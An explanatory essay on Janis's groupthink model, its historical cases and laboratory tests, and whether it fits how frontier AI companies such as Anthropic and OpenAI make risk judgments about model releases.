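# Groupthink, Viewpoint Diversity and Risk Judgments in AI Companies

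## The groupthink model and the charge against AI companies

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models and decide largely for themselves whether those models are safe enough to release. Critics say the companies are badly placed to judge this because the people who decide share a mission and a view of where AI is heading. Groupthink is the usual name for what goes wrong in such groups. The psychologist Irving Janis popularized the term in the 1970s, applying it to groups whose members care more about agreeing than about assessing their options realistically.

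Most of the reporting on shared belief concerns Anthropic. In November 2026 the Washington Post published an article based on interviews with more than a dozen people who know the company. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) reprints long extracts. The Post's reporters described a "constellation of beliefs treated as obvious, urgent and righteous": that AI will inevitably supersede humans, that the United States must limit China's AI, and that Claude, the company's model, might be conscious. Recruits went through a "culture interview", even for back-office jobs. Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, judged in *The Cult of Anthropic* that the company has perhaps the "most ideologically devoted employee base" of any model developer. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the company races to be first on the theory that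 no rival will act as responsibly.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, works to keep the company close-knit. In a February interview with Fortune (2026), he described speaking to the whole company for an hour every two weeks from a three- or four-page document, then taking questions. He also claimed success at "making everyone feel the mission".

This is decent evidence that many staff share a mission, but much weaker evidence about safety decisions. Several of the Post's witnesses are anonymous former employees, and none of these accounts follows a particular model through its review. Staff also disagree with one another, sometimes to the point of resigning in public. Critics usually rely on Janis's theory to infer that because staff think alike, they misjudge danger.

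### Who makes a risk judgment

A risk judgment is a company's estimate of how dangerous a model is, or its decision that the danger is low enough to train, use or release it. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's own subject experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. Colleagues criticise the draft, and trusted outsiders usually comment too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally learn of the decision afterwards, but they must approve the report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the dangers other developers' models already pose. Outside review is required if the Trust asks for it or, in some circumstances, when a model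 counts as "highly capable", which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes as a very high bar.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* divides the work differently. An internal Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards. When OpenAI revised the framework, it explained that the group's options include approving deployment and asking for more tests or stronger protections. Senior leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework remains the foundation of its approach.

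In both companies, then, a fairly small number of insiders normally makes the decision, and Janis had groups of that size in mind. A company of several thousand people is not a decision-making group in his sense, even if its employees express similar views on Slack.

### Janis's model

The journalist William H. Whyte (1952) coined the word in *Groupthink*, an article for Fortune. He used it for what he called "rationalized conformity", an articulate philosophy that holds the group's values to be right and good as well as convenient. His target was American society at large, including its schools, personnel departments and magazine fiction. Janis later narrowed the word to small groups making consequential decisions. He introduced the idea in a 1971 magazine article, expanded it into a book in 1972 and revised the book in 1982.

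Janis defined groupthink in 1972 as what happens in a cohesive group when "members' strivings for unanimity override their motivation to realistically appraise alternative courses of action". In his explanation, people who share responsibility for a grave decision feel anxious about it and calm one another by agreeing. His 1971 article, *Groupthink*, described the symptoms as a joint effort to keep up self-esteem and composure. Groupthink can happen in a group whose members are neither stupid nor cowardly.

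The causal chain begins with antecedent conditions, the circumstances that make groupthink likely. The chief one is cohesion: how strongly members want to belong to the group, whether from liking one another, commitment to the task or pride in the group. Janis held that moderate to high cohesion is necessary but not sufficient, according to the review of his model by Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*. Whether a cohesive group goes wrong depends on two further sets of conditions. One set consists of faults in how the organisation works:

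- The group is insulated from outside views.
- The leader is not impartial. Janis called this promotional leadership; directive leadership is the more general term for a leader who states a preferred option early and argues for it.
- No norms oblige the group to follow methodical procedures.
- Members have similar social backgrounds and a similar ideology.

The other set is about stress. Members face an outside threat and have little hope of finding a better solution than the leader's, or their self-esteem has temporarily dropped because they recently failed, the task seems too hard, or they see no morally acceptable option.

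Ideological homogeneity, meaning similarity in members' values and beliefs about the questions the group must decide, was a later addition to the groupthink model. The 1972 version had only four antecedents: cohesion, insulation, biased leadership and lack of method. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) recounts that Janis inferred homogeneity and external stress from his study of the Watergate cover-up, published in 1982. He had mentioned shared values in passing in 1971, but they had no formal place in the theory. The condition that matters most to the charge against AI companies therefore entered the model on thin evidence, from a single case that Janis was also using to test the theory.

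Watergate also showed that cohesion is hard to define. The psychologist Bertram Raven found that loyalty to Nixon and a strong wish to stay in the group, rather than mutual attraction, held Nixon's circle together. Janis replied that the core group was five men, not Raven's twelve, and that those five did get on. Experimenters have since measured cohesion as friendship, emotional closeness or shared goals, and Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, attributes some of their mixed results to these differences. The choice of measure matters for an AI company because colleagues can believe fervently in a mission without liking one another much.

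Given enough of these conditions, Janis argued, a group begins to seek concurrence for its own sake, and eight symptoms appear:

- Members share an illusion of invulnerability, which makes them over-optimistic and slow to heed warnings. Janis's example is Admiral Kimmel, the naval commander at Pearl Harbor, joking about Japanese carriers that his intelligence chief could no longer locate.
- They believe in the group's inherent morality and so neglect the ethical side of what they decide.
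- They rationalize together, finding a reason to discount each warning.
- They hold stereotyped views of opponents, as too evil to deal with or too weak to matter.
- They censor themselves, keeping a doubt private because the group seems to agree.
- They fall into an illusion of unanimity, taking silence for consent.
- They press anyone who does voice a doubt to drop it.
- Some appoint themselves "mindguards" and shield the leader from unwelcome information. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion Robert Kennedy took the adviser Arthur Schlesinger aside and told him not to push his objections any further, because the president had decided.

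In the 1982 book, Janis classed the first two symptoms as overestimation of the group, the next two as closed-mindedness, and the last four as pressure toward uniformity.

The symptoms lead to seven defects in decision-making. The group considers too few alternatives and too few objectives. It does not re-examine the risks of the option it first preferred or reconsider the options it rejected. Members search poorly for information, even from experts close at hand, and give most weight to facts that suit them. They also make no contingency plans. These defects make a good outcome less likely but still possible, so a decision's success or failure does not prove whether groupthink occurred.

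Janis also recommended remedies, including having the leader withhold their preference at the start, inviting outside experts to challenge the core members, assigning a devil's advocate at each general meeting, and holding a "second-chance" meeting to raise remaining doubts before the choice is final.

Janis thought the label "groupthink" should apply only when practically all the symptoms were present, along with the antecedents and the defects. Popular usage is far looser. In *Groupthink*, Ramon Aldag (2022), who co-wrote *Beyond Fiasco* three decades earlier, distinguishes four meanings now in use. Under the loosest, groupthink is any group process that comes before a bad outcome, so every bad outcome confirms it. Janis's own version can be shown to be wrong, and much of it did fail when researchers tested it.

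### What groupthink is not

Conformity means publicly going along with a view one does not hold. Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s showed that people do this even when the facts are obvious. Janis thought that groupthink involved sincere belief instead. In his account, people who feel more accepted in a group fear punishment less and so conform less outwardly, but their closeness makes them more likely to believe whatever the leader or the majority proposes. The distinction is less clear than Janis made it. When Clark McCauley reexamined Janis's cases in 1989, he classed the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions as compliance, meaning public agreement without private acceptance. The difference matters in practice because an anonymous reporting channel can only collect doubts that employees still have.

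Group polarization is the tendency of like-minded people to hold a more extreme version of their shared view after discussing it. It requires only that members start out leaning the same way, not a crisis, an overbearing leader or team spirit. The shift can be toward more caution or less. Safety reviewers who start out thinking a model is mostly harmless may convince each other that it is entirely harmless, while reviewers who start out worried may end up more worried than any of them was alone. Groupthink, by contrast, is a failure to examine the options, and in Janis's cases the unexamined option was usually the reckless one.

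A company that hires for belief in its mission, and whose doubters leave, will end up with people who agree before they discuss anything. All Anthropic's candidates take a culture interview, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it includes a question about putting the mission ahead of the future share price. Agreement that comes from selection can be honest. Nobody censors doubts or pressures dissenters, so most of Janis's symptoms would be missing, but a mistaken assumption that everyone held when they joined would still go unchallenged. Encouraging people to speak up does little when nobody disagrees. Critics who accuse AI companies of groupthink often seem to mean agreement through selection, which is a different claim from Janis's and needs different evidence and remedies.

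Selection also shows why the kind of diversity matters. Viewpoint diversity is difference in members' beliefs, values or judgments, which is distinct from difference in profession or in demographic characteristics such as sex, ethnicity or age. Janis combined social background and ideology in a single antecedent, but a team drawn from six countries and four professions may agree unanimously that superhuman AI is inevitable, while two engineers of the same age from the same university may disagree about it. A shared belief also matters more to some decisions than to others. Whether Claude might be conscious has little to do with whether it could help someone build a biological weapon, but a belief that a less careful rival would release something similar anyway matters a great deal to a marginal-risk argument.

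### What would count for or against the charge

Janis wrote in 1971 that groupthink might appear in business wherever small, cohesive groups make the decisions. He had in mind decisions made under severe stress, though, and a periodic safety review may or may not be stressful enough. Decisions with the stakes that Anthropic's leadership has described certainly would be. The Post quotes a 2022 memo in which Amodei put the chance that human-level AI destroys or permanently stunts humanity at 20 to 30 percent. The table restates each part of the model as something an observer with enough access could check for among the people who make a company's risk judgments.

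| Part of the model | It fits the company if | It does not fit if |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | Reviewers and executives strongly want to belong to the group | They stay mainly for pay or career and would leave easily |
| Insulation | The same insiders test, draft and decide | Outsiders see the full evidence before the decision and can publish their disagreement |
| Directive leadership | Executives make clear that they want a release before the reviewers report | Executives withhold their view until they have heard the assessment |
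| Lack of method | Reviewers loosen their criteria once results come in | The company sets criteria beforehand and keeps to them |
| Ideological homogeneity | Reviewers give much the same answers on how likely catastrophe is and whether rivals would do worse | Their answers differ widely |
| Stress | A rival's launch presses, and nobody sees a better option than the leader's | The company can delay at a bearable cost |
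| Overestimation of the group | Staff call AI dangerous but exempt their own company without evidence | Staff judge their own models as harshly as a competitor's |
| Closed-mindedness | Reviewers explain away each bad test result and assume that rivals are reckless | Bad results change plans, and reviewers check what rivals actually do |
| Pressure toward uniformity | Doubters keep quiet, or colleagues quieten them | Doubts reach the people who decide, in the doubters' own words |
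| Defective decisions | The choice is between releasing now and releasing with small changes | Delay, retraining and withdrawal all receive serious study |

An outsider can check some of the upper rows against published policies and job interviews. Checking the lower rows requires access to meetings, internal documents or candid surveys, which outsiders rarely get. By Janis's standard, a company that fits only the rows for cohesion and ideological homogeneity does not have groupthink, though it may have another problem.

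## Historical cases and official inquiries

Janis developed his model from historical documents, and wrote in 1971 that he had pored over hundreds of them, including reports of formal meetings and informal conversations among group members. Explanations that stopped at one person's fear, elation or prejudice seemed incomplete to him.

Janis's 1972 book compares four American failures with two successes. In 1941 Admiral Kimmel and his advisers at Pearl Harbor concentrated on training despite warnings of a Japanese attack. In 1950 President Truman and his advisers decided to send troops across the 38th parallel into North Korea. Kennedy's advisers backed the landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, and Johnson's escalated the war in Vietnam between 1964 and 1967. The successes were the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe and Kennedy's handling of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962.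 Janis derived the eight symptoms of groupthink, and some of its antecedents and consequences, from this comparison.

A hypothetical example shows the problem with this method. Suppose that seven in ten presidential advisory groups are close-knit and have a leader who makes his preference plain. Even if those features have no effect, about seven in ten disasters will come from such groups, and so will about seven in ten successes. Someone who reads mainly about disasters will find the features in most of them and take them for causes. Janis's two successful cases are too few to correct for this, especially since he chose them too. Aldag and Fuller went further and argued that a researcher who looks only at fiascoes cannot conclude anything, even about their causes.

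Hindsight can also distort historical case studies of groupthink. Aldag and Fuller cite research by Guzzo and colleagues, who found that people who learn of a bad outcome infer a bad process behind it. The historians and memoir writers who supply the evidence on Vietnam or the Bay of Pigs all knew the outcomes. Groupthink is also easy to find when one looks for it. *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, by Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues, lists decisions to which writers have applied the idea, including Ford's marketing of the Edsel, the sale of thalidomide and a mining company's dumping of slag into a river.

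### More systematic readings of the same cases

Several researchers tried to replace Janis's narrative judgments with counts and scores. The earliest attempt, according to Esser's 1998 review of most of this work, was by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in 1979. Tetlock compared public statements by leaders in three groupthink cases (Korea, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam) with statements from the Marshall Plan and the missile crisis. Leaders in the groupthink cases discussed the issues more simplistically and praised their own side more. They did not disparage their opponents more, although Janis's model includes stereotyped views of the enemy. Tetlock thought public statements might not be sensitive enough to reveal such stereotypes. They are also a doubtful guide to private thinking, because a president who has to win support for a war will simplify in public, however carefully advisers discussed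 the issues in private.

Clark McCauley's 1989 study distinguished compliance from sincere belief. He reviewed Janis's descriptions of each decision for signs of compliance and for eight possible antecedents he chose himself. He split the Cuban missile crisis into two decisions. Kennedy's advisers quickly agreed that the United States needed a tough military response, and McCauley counted that agreement as groupthink. They then argued carefully over what form the response should take before settling on a naval blockade.

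| Decision | Antecedents present, out of eight | McCauley's classification |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor | 3 | Groupthink through belief |
| Bay of Pigs | 5 | Groupthink with compliance |
| North Korea | 5 | Groupthink through belief |
| Vietnam | 6 | Groupthink with compliance |
| Watergate | 8 | Groupthink through belief |
| Missile crisis: respond with force | 6 | Groupthink through belief |
| Missile crisis: choose the blockade | 5 | No groupthink |
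| Marshall Plan | 4 | No groupthink |

Pearl Harbor, a disaster, had fewer of the antecedents of groupthink than the Marshall Plan, a success. Cohesion and outside threat were high in all eight decisions, so neither could separate good decisions from bad ones. Cohesion might still be necessary for groupthink, as Janis held, but its presence alone would not be evidence of groupthink. Aldag and Fuller counted the other six antecedents and found them in 21 of 36 possible instances (58 percent) across the groupthink decisions and 5 of 12 (42 percent) across the others. Without Watergate, the groupthink figure drops to 50 percent.

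McCauley concluded that the best predictors of groupthink were insulation, directive leadership and homogeneity. With only eight decisions and so many candidate predictors, some would look predictive by chance, so this finding is a hypothesis to test. His other suggestion, that a lack of homogeneity seemed to go with compliance, may matter more for AI companies. People who start out with different views and end up agreeing in public are probably hiding some disagreement, which people who started out alike wouldn't have.

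Tetlock and four colleagues returned to the subject in 1992 with a much more careful design. They took Janis's seven cases and added three that Janis had named as likely examples: Neville Chamberlain's appeasement of Nazi Germany, the 1975 rescue of the crew of the American ship Mayaguez from Cambodian captors, and the failed 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. For each case they used a Q sort, in which a rater orders a fixed set of statements about a group from least to most characteristic of it. They sorted the statements from the viewpoint of each historian who had written on the case and compared the resulting profile with ideal profiles of groupthink, other bad processes and vigilant decision-making.

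Their profiles supported Janis's classification of his original seven cases, and appeasement also fitted groupthink, but the two rescues did not. In both rescues, they wrote, policymakers displayed "many more symptoms of vigilance than of groupthink", yet the results were embarrassing. This gives some reassurance that hindsight did not drive the ratings, since raters who simply inferred bad process from bad outcomes would have faulted the rescues too. It also weakens the link between process and outcome. Choi and Kim (1999), in *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations*, point out that luck and execution also affect how a decision turns out, and contrast the Iran mission with Israel's successful raid at Entebbe.

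Tetlock's team then estimated the strength of each link in Janis's causal chain with a structural equation model, a statistical method for testing several proposed causes and effects at once. Structural and procedural faults, which Janis said included insulation, biased leadership and homogeneity, were strongly linked to concurrence-seeking. Concurrence-seeking was strongly linked to the symptoms of groupthink, and the symptoms to defective decisions. Cohesion and stressful circumstances, which Janis called a provocative situation, were only weakly linked to concurrence-seeking. Ten cases is a small sample for such a model, but McCauley had found similar results for both cohesion and stress with a cruder method.

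In *Decision Making during International Crises*, Herek, Janis and Huth (1987) scored the decision-making in 19 crises that American presidents had faced since the Second World War for seven defects, such as poor information search. Outside experts rated how each crisis had turned out for American interests and for international conflict. Crises with more defects tended to end worse on both measures. This is better evidence than Janis's original book for the model's link between defects and bad outcomes, because the crises were not confined to famous disasters. The study did not test whether groupthink caused the defects.

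Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, criticized the study's treatment of the Cuban missile crisis, its best-documented case. Welch argued that new evidence had shown the sources behind the scoring to be incomplete, which undermined both the study's conclusions and its criteria. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) responded in the same issue of the journal with *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*. If scholars could not agree on how well Kennedy's advisers had worked, the scores for less documented crises deserve even less confidence.

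Later work mostly supported the link between process and outcome. Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, coded 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993 and had 21 foreign-policy experts rate the outcomes. Group structure and information handling were both related to the outcomes, while situational factors mattered very little. An earlier analysis of the 19 crises, *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996), had traced errors in handling information to five conditions. Two of these, the lack of a tradition of impartial leadership and the lack of methodical procedures, were antecedents in Janis's sense. The other three were his categories of symptoms, such as closed-mindedness. Homogeneity, the antecedent that critics of AI companies rely on, was not among the five.

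### Presidents with their own reasons

Welch's complaint about old sources applies to Janis's founding cases too. In 1998 Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam using declassified documents, oral histories and participants' memoirs that had become available in the quarter-century after Janis's first book. He concluded that the wish to keep the group together had mattered less than Janis thought, and that Kennedy and Johnson had judged their options mainly by the political losses and reputational damage each might bring. In *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, the introduction to the journal issue that included Kramer's article, Turner and Pratkanis (1998) took him to be saying that a desire to hold on to power might itself produce groupthink in government. His evidence supports a reading less favorable to Janis's theory, in which the meetings were not the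 main problem.

Kramer reexamined the same two decisions that McCauley had classed as compliance. Their findings are compatible, because advisers could keep their doubts and still go along if the president had a political reason for his choice. In his study of the Iran–Contra affair, the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran, Paul 't Hart described a variant he called anticipatory compliance, in which members act on what they think the leader wants. He argued that this requires strong ties to the leader, not team spirit.

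The equivalent at an AI company would be a chief executive who sees delay mainly as losing customers or falling behind a rival. Such an executive could hear a frank, well-run safety discussion and still choose to release. Better discussion would help only if it changed how the executive saw the options.

### Two explanations of the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In the hours before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the solid rocket boosters, had warned that cold could stop the rubber O-rings from sealing the joints between booster segments. They advised against launching below 53°F, and the temperature at launch was 36°F. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study of the ‘Normalization of Deviance’* recounts how Thiokol's managers, under pressure from NASA,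 overruled them.

The decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger looks like a textbook case of groupthink, and several researchers have treated it as one. In *Groupthink and the space shuttle challenger accident*, Esser and Lindoerfer (1989) coded every statement in the presidential commission's report that bore on an element of Janis's model. Of the 88 statements, about twice as many pointed toward groupthink as away from it, and the ratio rose during the last 24 hours before launch and then stayed high.

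The two-to-one ratio is hard to interpret. Esser and Lindoerfer conceded that they had no comparison group, and that signs of bad decision-making would fit any theory of bad decision-making. Nobody has coded the report of a successful launch in the same way. Aldag and Fuller added that any group converges as a deadline nears, so the rise in the final day may only reflect people making up their minds. The statements also matched only parts of the model. As Turner and colleagues summarize the coding, there was evidence for pressure on dissenters, rationalization and mindguards, and some for stress, but little for most of the supposed causes, including cohesion, a partial leader and homogeneity.

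Other researchers reached different conclusions from the same commission report. Moorhead, Ference and Neck reported cohesion, insulation, promotional leadership and all eight symptoms of groupthink. In 1995, Esser reported six antecedents but only five symptoms, and said that illusions of invulnerability were absent, although Esser and Lindoerfer had found evidence of them in 1989. Because trained readers of the same document disagreed this much about which parts of the syndrome were present, the total count is weak evidence.

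The sociologist Diane Vaughan was looking for an organisation that had broken its own rules, and the commission's report seemed to describe one. In the archives, however, she found that NASA had a clear decision procedure and had followed it consistently. Her 1996 book on the launch called what had happened the normalization of deviance. *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006) describes how NASA accepted one O-ring anomaly, then more and more, until flying with damaged O-rings was routine.

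Vaughan's *System Effects* explains how competent engineers could come to accept anomalies. The shuttle was an experimental vehicle, and something unexpected happened on every flight, so engineers did not treat an anomaly in itself as a warning. A flight with damage was often followed by one with less damage or none, which convinced them that their fix had worked. Some incidents fell outside the accepted range but came from circumstances so unusual that nobody expected them again. Others recurred so often that engineers came to see them as predicted behaviour. Each safe return strengthened the belief that the anomalies were acceptable. NASA did ground the shuttle for problems it recognised as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, but the schedule and budget did not allow it to stop for a thorough analysis of ambiguous problems that the vehicle seemed to tolerate.

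NASA's extensive reviews did not catch the drift. Its Flight Readiness Review had four tiers and was formal, adversarial and open to all. But reviewers at each tier depended on the project engineers for their data and analysis, so they ratified a judgment they had no independent means of questioning. NASA's internal safety staff relied on the agency for money and authority and could not run their own tests. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy. Nobody hid the O-ring problem, and everyone at the agency knew its history, but the organisation's structure obscured how serious it was.

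The groupthink account and Vaughan's account imply different remedies. If the launch decision failed because people silenced doubts, the remedy is to change the meeting, by having the leader hold back their own view, someone argue the other side, and the group meet again before it commits. On Vaughan's account, even a perfectly open meeting on the evening before the launch would have come years too late. The Thiokol engineers did speak up, but they lacked the data to persuade managers who could point to a long record of safe returns. The remedy would have to start earlier, with who can run tests, who pays the safety staff, and whether anyone periodically asks how a long-accepted anomaly would look to a newcomer.

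Vaughan's account of the Challenger disaster overlaps with the groupthink reading. She faults the presidential commission for ignoring how managers' power over engineers stifled the engineers' input, a complaint that fits Janis's theory. Discover's *Looking Back at the Challenger Disaster* mentions another element of the groupthink reading, the overconfidence of an agency that had never lost a crew in flight. Vaughan also discusses this confidence, which she attributes to the flight record.

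NASA's changes after Challenger were close to a trial of the narrower remedy. The agency moved or retired the managers responsible, let engineers take part in every level of the Flight Readiness Review, and had astronauts sign the final authorization. It did not give its new safety office the direct authority that the commission had asked for, and local safety offices still got their funding from the activities they oversaw. In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry because a piece of foam had struck its wing at launch. Foam had struck the shuttle on every mission. While Columbia was in orbit, worried engineers had asked for satellite images of the wing, and managers had refused.

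Vaughan's two cases are the best evidence in the case literature that including more people in a discussion is not enough, but this evidence has limits. Vaughan worked on the staff of the board that investigated Columbia and wrote a chapter of its report, so the board's agreement with her theory is not independent confirmation. Both cases are also disasters, so they share the flaw in Janis's work. Most organisations that run complicated machinery live with known anomalies, and nobody has counted how often it was reasonable to accept them.

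### Iraq and Covid-19

Official investigators have since used Janis's term. In July 2004 the US Senate's intelligence committee blamed a "group think" dynamic for the mistaken judgment that Iraq had active programmes for weapons of mass destruction. It found that analysts had presumed the programmes existed, read ambiguous evidence as confirmation, and failed to use their agencies' procedures for challenging assumptions.

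Robert Jervis, a political scientist who had earlier studied for the CIA why it failed to foresee the fall of the Shah of Iran, objected that groupthink was the wrong diagnosis. Janis's theory concerns small groups that meet, but the judgment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction developed among many analysts in several agencies. Foreign intelligence services held much the same view, including those of countries that opposed the war. Jervis thought the belief was a plausible inference from Saddam Hussein's past conduct and his evasiveness toward inspectors, and that better analysis would probably have made the agencies less certain without reversing their conclusion.

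His objection is persuasive, but it leaves a problem that may be harder to fix. Correlated errors are mistakes that several people make because they share assumptions or sources, and they can occur without any meeting or pressure to agree. Agencies that rely on the same defectors and the same history can each honestly reach the wrong answer, and their agreement then looks like corroboration.

In its first report, published in July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, an influenza outbreak, and that ministers had received too narrow a range of scientific advice and had not challenged it enough. It said that groupthink often undermined the advice, using the word more loosely than Janis did, to mean a shared assumption that nobody tested. It recommended that governments bring in "red teams", outsiders who attack plans and the evidence behind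 them. This is a reasonable precaution, but a red team of influenza specialists might have passed the same plan. The advisers needed people with a different picture of the next pandemic, such as those who had fought SARS in East Asia.

### What the cases predict for an AI company

If these cases are a guide, an observer will learn little about how well an AI company judges risk from how close-knit its staff are. The company's decisions are likely to be worst when an executive reveals the preferred answer before the review, or when reviewers have no fixed method. An observer with access to internal records could count how many alternatives to immediate release reviewers seriously examined for each of the company's releases, and compare the counts.

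A confidential survey could test a prediction from McCauley's distinction. In a company of like-minded people, staff will say much the same in private as in meetings, but they will disagree with equally qualified outsiders. If private answers are far more pessimistic than public ones, the company has a compliance problem, and protected channels for dissent should help.

Vaughan's account predicts that when a company treats a test result as a warning in one risk report, its later reports will describe the same result as expected behaviour, justified mainly by the lack of visible harm since the last release. This will happen without anyone breaking a rule. Outsiders could check the prediction by comparing published reports. It fails if the company keeps its original criteria, or relaxes them only after new experiments that could have supported keeping them.

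## Laboratory tests of the groupthink model

Experimenters can change one condition and see what happens, which historians studying past decisions cannot do. Since 1977, a few researchers have varied one or two of Janis's antecedent conditions in small groups and recorded how each group reached its decision. Turner and Pratkanis counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in the model's first 25 years. Esser's review, in the same journal issue, covers eleven laboratory studies.

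According to Rose, researchers in most experiments put students in groups of three to six and give them 20 to 40 minutes to solve an invented problem. They tape the discussion and have the members fill in questionnaires before or after it. The problems vary widely, from ranking the supplies that survived a fire at sea to advising a university on how to recruit students. Esser objects to the ranking tasks because a group that only has to put a given list in order can't make the mistake of coming up with too few options.

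Matie Flowers ran the earliest experiment in Esser's review. Flowers formed forty groups of four and asked each group to play the administrators of a high school with money trouble, failing teachers and a possible strike. Half the groups consisted of friends and half of strangers. Flowers had trained some of the leaders to invite everyone's views and the others to press for their own solution and a unanimous vote. Each member also held some facts about the school that nobody else in the group had, so Flowers could count how many of these facts members shared. The count can be used to detect self-censorship without relying on members to report it, although members may also leave out a fact because they forgot it or thought it unimportant.

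In Flowers's experiment, groups with a pushy leader proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the facts. Whether the members were friends made no difference, and Flowers suggested that Janis's theory might have to drop cohesion as a critical variable. Later experiments have mostly confirmed both results.

### Cohesion

Experimenters have tested cohesion, which Janis thought necessary for groupthink, more than any other factor, and they have created it in different ways. The table draws on the summaries by Esser and by Aldag and Fuller.

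| Experiment | Source of cohesion | Effect of cohesion |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers, 1977 | Members were friends | None |
| Courtright, 1978 | Experimenter told members they were compatible | Less open disagreement, but only where instructions also discouraged argument; no better or worse solutions |
| Fodor and Smith, 1982 | The best group could win a reward | None |
| Callaway and Esser, 1984 | Experimenters told members they were compatible | None in the planned analysis |
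| Leana, 1985 | Members had worked together in class for 15 weeks | More facts shared |
| Moorhead and Montanari, 1986 | Student teams had competed together in a business simulation | Less self-censorship, more alternatives considered |

Leana's experiment is the hardest to reconcile with Janis's model. Leana gave 52 groups 20 minutes to decide whom a business should lay off. The cohesive groups were made up of classmates who really knew one another, and they withheld fewer facts than the groups of strangers did. This makes sense if people speak more freely among colleagues who accept them, as Janis thought, although he still listed self-censorship as a symptom of groupthink. Reviewers disagree about what Moorhead and Montanari found on dissent. Esser reports that close-knit teams discouraged dissent more, while Aldag and Fuller report that cohesion increased dissent.

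After their planned comparison found no effect, Callaway and Esser re-sorted their groups by how cohesive the members said they were. Groups of intermediate cohesion did best, and highly cohesive groups without a good procedure tended to do worst. Janis would have predicted the second result. But re-sorting data after a null result makes it more likely that researchers will find a pattern by chance, and according to Aldag and Fuller, this pattern appeared on only one of the two tasks. The other task was a puzzle whose single correct answer soon becomes obvious.

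Turner and colleagues produced the best laboratory evidence in Janis's favour. They thought earlier experiments fell short because friends do not necessarily see themselves as a group, and a crisis at an imaginary school has no consequences for students. They put 180 students into groups of three. Members of the cohesive groups wore name tags with labels such as "Barracuda" and spent five minutes listing what they had in common, while the other groups listed their differences. To threaten the pride of half the groups, the experimenters set up a video camera and said they would use tapes of badly functioning groups for training on campus and in companies.

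Each group then had to propose a fix for an assembly line on which work piled up in front of an ageing worker called Joe. Coders scored the solutions from 1, for ideas that the facts of the case ruled out, to 7, for solutions such as rotating the workers every hour.

| Average quality of solution | Threat | No threat |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesive groups | 2.39 | 3.40 |
| Other groups | 3.87 | 2.32 |

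Under threat, cohesive groups did clearly worse than the others. Without a threat they did better, although that difference could be chance. A follow-up with 41 groups, all cohesive, also found that threat hurt performance. Groups under threat averaged 2.17, compared with 3.66 for groups under no threat. Other groups faced the same threat but had an excuse. The experimenters played background music and warned them that it would probably hurt their performance, though it had made no difference in a trial run. These groups averaged 3.68, as good as groups under no threat.

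Turner's team concluded that groupthink is a way of protecting the group's good opinion of itself. If so, staff who see their company as the careful developer will handle a test result worst when it casts doubt on that image. The team also warned that some of Janis's remedies, such as a second-chance meeting or a visiting critic, might backfire by making the threat to the group's self-image feel worse.

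However, their experiments did not support the middle of Janis's model, in which the symptoms of groupthink cause poor decisions. Cohesive groups reported less self-censorship, and in both experiments the symptoms did not cluster in the groups that decided badly. There was also some doubt about whether the treatment worked, because members of the cohesive groups in the first experiment did not rate their groups as more cohesive. A separate check on 72 students, using better questionnaires, did find a difference.

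In 1994 Brian Mullen and three colleagues combined nine laboratory studies of cohesion and decision quality in a meta-analysis. According to Esser, they found no overall relationship. Their data weakly suggested that cohesion did harm in large groups, and in groups where it meant that members liked one another rather than that they were committed to the task or proud of the group. In 1993 Bernthal and Insko had found a similar difference between kinds of cohesion in an experiment with 46 groups. *The Relation Between Group Cohesiveness and Performance*, another meta-analysis on which Mullen worked, reports that cohesion has a small benefit for group performance in general.

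Critics of AI companies mostly describe commitment to a mission, which is more like commitment to a task than like friendship. On this evidence, task commitment is the less worrying of the two. But the comparison is weak because a student who wants to do well in a half-hour exercise has no stake in any particular answer, whereas people who join an AI company for its mission usually already believe that the company should be building its models.

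### Directive leadership

Laboratory tests support the model best on leadership. Fodor and Smith gave forty groups of five a leader who had scored either high or low on a test of the need for power. Groups with high-scoring leaders shared fewer facts, considered fewer options and showed less moral concern. In Leana's experiment, groups with directive leaders discussed fewer solutions and tended to go along with the leader's early proposals. In private, members of these groups agreed with the leader's solution less than members of other groups did. This is compliance, which McCauley also saw in the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions. In the experiment, it appeared within 20 minutes among students who had nothing to lose by objecting.

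Richardson's 1994 experiment, which Esser summarizes, varied the leader's style and the members' disposition to conform. Only the leader's style mattered. Groups with directive leaders reported more self-censorship and mindguarding, and they decided faster on fewer facts. *Testing the groupthink model* (Ahlfinger and Esser, 2001) describes an experiment with the same two variables and much the same results. The two reports are similar enough that they may share data, so it is safer to count them as one experiment. By Rose's count, the leader's style influenced four of the fifteen symptoms and defects that Ahlfinger and Esser measured.

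Moorhead and Montanari found mixed results in a study of student teams. Leaders who promoted a solution discouraged dissent, but their teams considered more alternatives than teams with impartial leaders.

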